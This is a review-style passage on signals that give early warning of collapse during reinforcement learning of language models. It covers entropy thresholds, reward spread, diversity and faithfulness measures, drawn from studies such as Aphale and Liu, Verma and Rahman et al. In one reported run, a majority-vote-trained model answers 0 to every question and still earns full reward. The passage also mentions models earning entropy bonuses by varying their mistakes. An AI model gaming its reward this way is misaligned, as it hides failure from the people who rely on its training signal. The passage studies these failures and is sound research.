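The earliest warning would come before reinforcement learning starts. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, looked for one in versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Base saved after five different numbers of passes of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 programming problems. They then trained each saved model for 400 steps of GRPO, with eight rollouts per problem and rewards from unit tests. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

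The signal is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution immediately after the prompt, averaged over 40 programming problems. Computing it takes one forward pass per problem and requires no generated solutions or correct answers. The table's last column comes from a single seed, and the other columns are averages over three seeds.

| Fine-tuning passes | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Entropy lost, steps 10 to 150 |
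|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 24% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 44% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 56% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 28% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 64% |

Models with higher single-attempt accuracy before GRPO tended to reach a lower peak pass@10 during training. After the researchers removed average differences between seeds, the rank correlation between the two across the 15 combinations of model and seed was −0.75, and the correlation between entropy before GRPO and peak pass@10 was +0.69.

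Fifteen observations from one series of models cannot show that entropy is the cause. Anything that changes steadily with more fine-tuning would correlate with the outcome, and the number of passes alone predicts the order of the five average peaks perfectly. The gap was also much smaller in a more careful test after training, with 128 samples per problem. In that test, pass@10 was 0.597 for the model with one pass of fine-tuning and 0.553 for the one with 5.8 passes.

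Aphale and Liu suggest treating a model as high-risk if its entropy is below 0.18 nats, a threshold they chose from the same series. For the seed they used, the threshold flags three of the five models, including the one with the second-highest average peak, but misses the one with the second-lowest. They stress that the ordering should carry over to other models but the exact threshold may not.

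A parallel series with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Base tests that claim. All four models had an average entropy above the 0.18 threshold and improved, with a final pass@10 between 0.841 and 0.884, so the threshold did not wrongly flag any of them. But higher entropy did not correspond to a higher peak. The model with the highest entropy (0.399) had the lowest peak (0.861), while the one with the lowest entropy (0.185) peaked at 0.888.

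Aphale and Liu explain the difference between the two series by how often GRPO gets a usable signal. With eight rollouts, if the success rate is below 8.3%, more than half of the groups are all correct or all wrong and so produce no update. The DeepSeek models started between 35% and 41%. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model started at 18.7% but fell to 2.0% by step 200 in one run. At that rate, about 85% of groups would produce no update.

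### The stopping rule at step 150

Aphale and Liu also propose a rule for stopping training early. Every ten steps they measured the first-token entropy on five problems and kept the lowest value. The rule stops the run if this value falls by more than 50% between steps 10 and 150. It would have stopped two of the five Qwen runs and saved 62.5% of the planned steps in each.

In the run that did worst, a warning at step 150 would have come too late. Single-attempt accuracy had already fallen from 18.7% before GRPO to 8.5% at step 50, the first evaluation. Between steps 50 and 200, pass@10 dropped from 0.527 to 0.176 and the lowest entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005. Because entropy and accuracy declined together, stopping at step 150 would mainly have saved computing time.

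The reading at step 10 looks more useful. Its rank correlation with peak pass@10 was +0.82, higher than for entropy before training or for the drop by step 150. Researchers could use it to compare candidate models after only ten steps each, although Aphale and Liu do not propose a threshold.

### Entropy and reward spread on a dashboard

In the handbook that also reported the small pass@64 loss on Qwen3-14B, Verma claims that most failing runs give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. He recommends watching five quantities:

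| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Entropy per token | Below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row |
| Standard deviation of rewards | Falls towards zero |
| Divergence from the starting model | Above about 0.5 |
| Gradient size | Sudden spikes, with clipping at 1.0 |
| Unreadable or badly formatted responses | A rising share |

He presents these as starting points to adjust, not universal limits. Entropy, divergence, gradient size and formatting can all be measured without knowing the correct answers. Measuring the spread of rewards requires whatever is needed to compute the rewards.

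The chapter that claims 30 to 100 steps does not support the figure with a set of runs. The clearest supporting case elsewhere in the book is a run in which Qwen3-14B was trained to fix bugs in real software, with a reward for passing the tests. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and responses shrank to about four tokens. Verma says the fall in entropy was visible 30 steps before the reward made the failure obvious.

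His own threshold would have given much less warning in that run. If entropy fell in a straight line, it passed 0.10 around step 25, and the alarm, which requires ten consecutive low readings, would have come around step 35. If entropy fell by a constant percentage per step, the alarm would have come around step 26. Either way, entropy would already have been close to its lowest value.

A signal that moves 30 to 100 steps before the reward might still move at the same time as accuracy, or after it. Verma reports elsewhere in the book that, in his runs, the training reward trails the model's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps. Comparing entropy with frequent tests on held-out problems would show which moves first.

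Verma reports that in four runs of an agent that searches for information over several turns, the number of turns per task became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Turns can be counted without knowing the correct answers. He suggests saving the model and intervening when the count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, but he calibrated that threshold on these same runs, one of which ended because it ran out of memory. Solutions to mathematics problems have no turns to count, though a sudden change in their length or number of reasoning steps might serve the same purpose.

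Verma recommends stopping a run automatically only when entropy is low, the rewards have almost no spread, and held-out accuracy is not improving. An entropy rule once stopped one of his runs while it was still learning, and the extra conditions guard against that. But measuring accuracy requires known answers, and the rule cannot stop a run until accuracy has stopped improving. Low entropy by itself triggers only a warning and a saved copy of the model.

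### How long a model lasts before collapse

He et al.'s Model Collapse Step measures how long a model can train on a self-generated reward before it collapses. They propose it as an indicator of how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning, to avoid full training runs. Under their sharpening theory, a model whose confident answers are usually right should last longer and also be a better starting point for training on correct labels.

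He and colleagues include this measure in a programme of training without labels, but finding the step at which a model collapses requires true answers. This is because the collapse is seen as a fall in reward accuracy, the share of self-generated rewards that match those a correct label would give. The measure is therefore consistent with the programme only if "unsupervised" describes the reward that trains the model and not the measurement. A small labelled set would be enough to compare several models, and would still cost much less than labelling all the training data.

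The measure also depends on the training settings, which greatly changed when models collapsed in He and colleagues' experiments. It can therefore rank models only if they are all trained in exactly the same way.

Even then, a developer can't use it to decide when to stop the run in progress, because it can be measured only after the run collapses. It could help a developer choose which of several models to train, which is also the intended use of Aphale and Liu's entropy reading.

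### Lead times under self-generated rewards

The signals differ most in how much notice they give.

| Signal | True answers needed | Alarm | Notice before the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEI | No | Above 1.013 | Early in training, no number of steps |
| Entropy before GRPO | No | Below 0.18 nats | Available before the run starts |
| Entropy lost by step 150 | No | More than 50% | None in the worst run |
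| Entropy per token | No | Below 0.10 for ten steps | 30–100 steps claimed, relative to the reward |
| Turns per task | No | Above 1.5 times the usual level | About 15 steps, relative to the reward |
| Model Collapse Step | Yes | None | None for the run that produces it |

Except for the Model Collapse Step, these results come from runs whose reward was based on correct answers, tests or other outside checks. Such runs can also collapse, but their reward falls when accuracy does, so a separate warning is less necessary.

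Jin and colleagues' programming experiments come closest to showing an early warning under a self-generated reward. In the run that rewarded probability disparity, entropy had clearly fallen by step 50, at least 30 steps before the measured loss of solvable problems on AIME 2024. But single-attempt accuracy on programming problems had already peaked by step 50, so entropy did not clearly move first.

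## Where diversity misleads as a warning

Lost diversity can mislead as a warning because a model with more varied outputs does not always learn better. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model and two Qwen models on only eight mathematics problems each. The Llama model's solutions stayed more varied than those of the Qwen models, but it improved less on new problems.

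### Llama and Qwen under weak supervision

The experiments used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and covered mathematics, science and two kinds of generated graph puzzle. Rahman and colleagues trained each model with GRPO on problems that it had solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. They weakened the supervision by cutting the training set to as few as eight problems, replacing correct labels with wrong ones, or replacing the labels with self-generated rewards.

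When trained on eight problems with correct labels, the models differed greatly in how soon the training reward levelled off. The saturation step is the first step at which the reward reaches 99% of its maximum for the run. The table gives the gain in single-attempt accuracy up to that step, in percentage points. Gains in the same field are averaged over two benchmarks.

| Training field and model | Saturation step | Gain, same field | Gain, another field |
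|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 24.2 | 10.5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 22.4 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 9.9 | 32.3 |
| Science, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Graph puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 14.1 | 21.0 |
| Graph puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 6.0 | 9.1 |

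In every field, the Llama model levelled off first and gained least. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it memorized the answers, while the Qwen models went on learning reasoning that carried over to other problems. But the Llama models were already instruction-tuned and the Qwen models were not, so some of Qwen's gain may come from learning the answer format. The ranking within the Qwen family is also uncertain. For Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on mathematics, the gains in the paper's appendix average 29.2 points instead of 22.4, which would put it ahead of Qwen's mathematics model.

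In the noisy-label experiments, the model's own most common wrong answer replaced the correct answer to some of the training problems (usually 2,048). Most models tolerated 30% wrong labels. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but the Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse from 50% upwards. On mathematics, Llama's training reward followed almost the same curve at every label error rate, so it apparently learned wrong answers as easily as right ones.

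Self-generated rewards did worse. With 1,024 training problems, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving when trained on majority votes, and training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics under both rewards, even as the rewards rose.

An early plateau in the reward is a bad sign when the labels are correct, but it is hard to use as a warning. The saturation step depends on the highest reward in the whole run, so nobody can be sure of it until the run ends. When the reward comes from majority votes, a plateau may mean only that the rollouts agree. Rahman and colleagues advise watching for a flat reward together with flat test performance, but measuring test performance requires labelled problems.

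### How they measured diversity and faithfulness

To measure diversity, Rahman and colleagues drew 16 solutions to each of eight problems and asked GPT-4o whether pairs of solutions used different strategies. Solutions with the same strategy formed a cluster. If p_i is the share of solutions in cluster i and K is the number of clusters, the score for a problem is

diversity = (exp(−Σ p_i log p_i) − 1) / (K − 1)

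or 0 if there is only one cluster. The exponential is the effective number of clusters, which equals K when all clusters are the same size.

Dividing by K − 1 turns the score into a measure of evenness. Suppose a model uses five strategies, one for eight solutions and the other four for two each. The effective number is 4 and the score is 0.75. If the model then drops three strategies and splits its solutions evenly between the remaining two, the score rises to 1. The judge is also instructed to count two solutions as different if they share a general approach but differ in an important intermediate step, so a model that makes many different mistakes can score high.

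A solution is faithful, as the paper defines it, if its written reasoning supports the final answer, even if that answer is wrong. OpenAI's o3 model labelled each solution aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. When Rahman and colleagues measured diversity among faithful solutions only, Llama's lead disappeared. Much of its variety was apparently in text that had little to do with how it reached the answer.

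They conclude that low faithfulness explains why models fail under weak supervision. Their results support this for mathematics, but in science all the models were highly faithful, and on graph puzzles Llama was about as faithful as Qwen. Diversity among faithful solutions identified the model that generalized best in all three fields, but with only two or three models per field, many other measures would have done the same. Two other language models agreed fairly well with the judge, o3 (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65), but this check covered only 16 outputs, all from a Qwen model, and the main finding is about Llama.

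Rahman and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment on the starting model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full reasoning or with final solutions only. The version trained on full reasoning was more faithful, and it later improved under reinforcement learning, both with eight labelled problems and with majority votes as the reward. The version trained on solutions only did not, even after extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. But fine-tuning on long reasoning changes much more than faithfulness, so the experiment does not show that faithfulness caused the improvement.

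The diversity scores come only from runs with eight problems and correct labels. They show that high diversity can accompany poor learning, but not whether a fall in diversity precedes collapse under a self-generated reward. Even the contrast between the models depends on the problems used, since Llama's solutions were much less varied on MATH-500 than on its training problems.

### One answer after different reasoning

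A run rewarded by majority vote shows that it matters which kind of diversity one measures. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it answered 0 to every question. On a question about the amount of sucrose needed to make a solution of a given concentration, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. On another, about the top speed of a wheel turning against friction, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because all the other rollouts for the same question also answered 0.

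Only the answers had collapsed, not the written reasoning, so a measure that compares reasoning, such as embedding distance, could have looked normal. Average entropy per token could also have looked normal, because the final answer is only a few tokens long. Each problem would have had only one distinct answer, but a healthy model also gives a single answer to an easy problem.

The spread of answers across problems should have exposed this collapse without labels, because unrelated science questions don't all have the same answer. Faithfulness, which measures whether the reasoning supports the final answer, should have exposed it too, because a derivation of 68.4 grams does not support an answer of 0. Rahman and colleagues report neither measure for this run, so we don't know whether either would have changed before accuracy fell. Faithfulness also would not detect a model that reasons consistently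 towards a wrong answer.

The spread of answers across problems may stop being useful as a warning once training rewards it. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) gave a small Transformer a bonus for spreading its answers across the batch. The bonus stopped the drift towards a single answer, but a different pattern shared across problems replaced it, and accuracy still suffered.

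Ding's theory also suggests that a varied starting model can be at greater risk. In its simplest form, every problem has two possible answers, and three rollouts vote. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability p, the average update to the log-odds of that answer is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

All problems also share a parameter that can push every answer the same way. While p is below about 0.79, F grows as the model becomes more certain, and undecided problems amplify any such push; above that threshold, they dampen it. Training collapses onto one answer if the number of problems exceeds a critical value roughly proportional to 1 / ln(0.096/F). Raising p from 0.60 to 0.70 makes this critical value about five times as large, and a model that starts with p above 0.79 on every problem never collapses in this way.

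This would explain why He and colleagues saw models trained on small datasets reach consensus without collapsing. It also conflicts with Aphale and Liu's proposal, made for correct-label training, that low starting entropy is the danger. In Ding's Transformer experiments, collapse was more common when starting entropy was higher. But forecasts for individual runs, made from the untrained network, were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

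### What a fall in entropy can mean

When a model is rewarded for certainty, falling entropy is not an independent warning sign, because the model earns the reward by lowering its entropy. An alarm based on falling entropy would have given a false warning in Jin, Zhao and colleagues' successful self-certainty run with Qwen3-4B. A drop in the number of different answers has the same problem when the reward is based on majority votes, because the model earns that reward by giving the same answer more often.

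Entropy can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split average token entropy by outcome:

H = p₊H₊ + p₋H₋

Here p₊ and p₋ are the shares of correct and wrong solutions, and H₊ and H₋ are their average token entropies. Suppose wrong solutions average 0.6 nats and correct ones 0.3. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80% and neither average changes, entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.36 nats. In all 12 models where the two were compared on the same questions, wrong solutions had higher entropy than correct ones, although the difference was within sampling error in two of them.

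Two Qwen2.5 models trained on correct labels with six different algorithms showed no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but accuracy on MATH-500 still ended well above its starting value, at 61.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.0% for the 7-billion one. The low entropy would have been a false alarm for collapse, though it was a correct sign of narrowing, because GTPO also left the lowest pass@64 and the fewest distinct correct methods at both sizes.

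In another run, the 7-billion-parameter model did collapse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. The failure was clearly visible in response length, which grew to the limit over the same steps, and in format, as the share of responses with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Each algorithm had only one run per model size, so these runs are useful counterexamples but give a poor estimate of how often entropy misleads. Jin, Gao and colleagues similarly concluded that the relation between entropy and performance varies with the task.

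Agreement among rollouts is ambiguous too, because without labels, convergence on a wrong answer looks the same as convergence on a right one. The AIME 2025 run in which nearly all rollouts agreed but accuracy was zero would have looked like a success.

### Entropy bonuses

Many training recipes add a bonus for high entropy, which makes entropy harder to interpret. The model can earn the bonus by varying its wording or its mistakes instead of its methods. In an extreme case from Li and colleagues' comparison, rewarding entropy in correct solutions pushed equation diversity close to its maximum while pass@8 fell by more than half.

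*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) isolates the effect in a toy model with a known number of valid choices. Changing only the weight of a reward for correct formatting shifted the final entropy by up to 2.45 nats but barely changed the measure of exploration. An entropy threshold would have flagged some of these runs and not others, although they explored about equally well.

The benefit of an entropy bonus depends on the task. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus improved performance on Countdown, where problems have many solutions, but reduced it on MATH-500. In *DyJR* (2026), average accuracy was 29.8% without a bonus and 29.7% with a standard one, while replaying recently accepted solutions raised it to 34.1%. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that simply maximizing entropy often made the text incoherent. High entropy in a run with a bonus may therefore show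 only that the bonus is raising entropy.

### Entropy that rises before or during failure

All the entropy alarms proposed so far respond to low or falling entropy, but some models fail while their entropy rises. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on two datasets each, with rewards based on checking the answer. In all four runs, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed, between about steps 160 and 600.

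They also estimated how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy. When they skipped the updates that would raise it most, all four settings stayed stable throughout training. When they also skipped those that would lower it most, training collapsed earlier than before, at about step 250 instead of 500 for Gemma on MATH-500. This suggests that rising entropy helped cause the failures. The results don't show that it gives early warning, because entropy and reward changed at about the same time. The researchers also deliberately chose settings that collapse, so their runs can't show how often entropy rises without causing harm.

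*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes late surges in entropy in agents trained over many steps, after which the reward stalled or dropped. Entropy can also rise under self-generated rewards, as it did after step 15 in Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run and in the incoherent text that Shafayat and colleagues saw after collapse. An entropy alarm would therefore need an upper limit as well as a lower one, and both are hard to set in general because models start at different levels. A search agent in Verma's handbook started at 0.188 nats per token, while Jin, Zhao and colleagues' programming model started at 1.05. Verma's lower limit of 0.10 is a fall of about half for the agent and of 90% for the programming model.

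### What a sound test would report

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested alarms on general training logs using a method that would suit diversity signals. They matched 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones from the same sources, covering pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At any point in a run, each monitor could use only the log up to that point, and it could raise only one alarm per run. They set each monitor's threshold on runs from other sources, aiming for at most one false alarm per five healthy runs.

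The best monitor, a set of decision trees, caught 41% of the failures. At the same error rates, it would raise about eight correct alarms and 16 false ones in 100 runs if one run in five failed. A threshold on divergence from the starting model caught 51%, but Zhao, Li and colleagues set it aside because they had also used divergence to label 38 of the runs as failures. Entropy has much the same problem in a run that rewards certainty, because the reward directly lowers entropy.

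A comparable test for label-free training would define collapse by true accuracy on held-out problems, which the monitor does not use. YSS and colleagues count a collapse when the reward drops by more than half within 50 steps and stays down for at least ten. That rule would work for self-generated rewards if it used true accuracy instead of the reward. The test would also need runs with correct labels, to show whether the same signal and threshold work for both kinds of reward.

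Healthy runs matter as much as failed ones when testing a warning signal, and there have to be enough of them. Zero false alarms in ten healthy runs would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. The runs also have to be long, since He and colleagues' most stable run looked healthy until about step 1,000. Without healthy runs for comparison, signals can be misread. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) reports that eight of eleven label-free signals looked better in image models that had lost part of what they had learned than in models that had not. The best alarms caught only 9 of 26 declines near their onset, and they also went off in some healthy runs.

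Measurements of lead time should include late alarms as well as early ones. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this for models that turn harmful during fine-tuning. Four alarms came before the failure, 16 at the moment of failure and four afterwards, so the median lead was zero. A monitor can have a high detection rate even if most of its alarms are late. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a monitor for repetitive text detected 99% of failures in one model, but mostly after they had begun.

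An entropy alarm should also have to predict collapse better than the step number does. Entropy falls over time in most runs, and collapse becomes more likely as training goes on, so the alarm may carry no extra information. In robotics, *RESCUE* (2026) found that a score based only on elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly. *EgoOddball* (2026) therefore puts a step counter through the same calibration as the monitor under test. For label-free training, the equivalent is to compare the model saved at the alarm with one saved at a fixed step chosen from earlier runs, on both pass@1 and pass@k.
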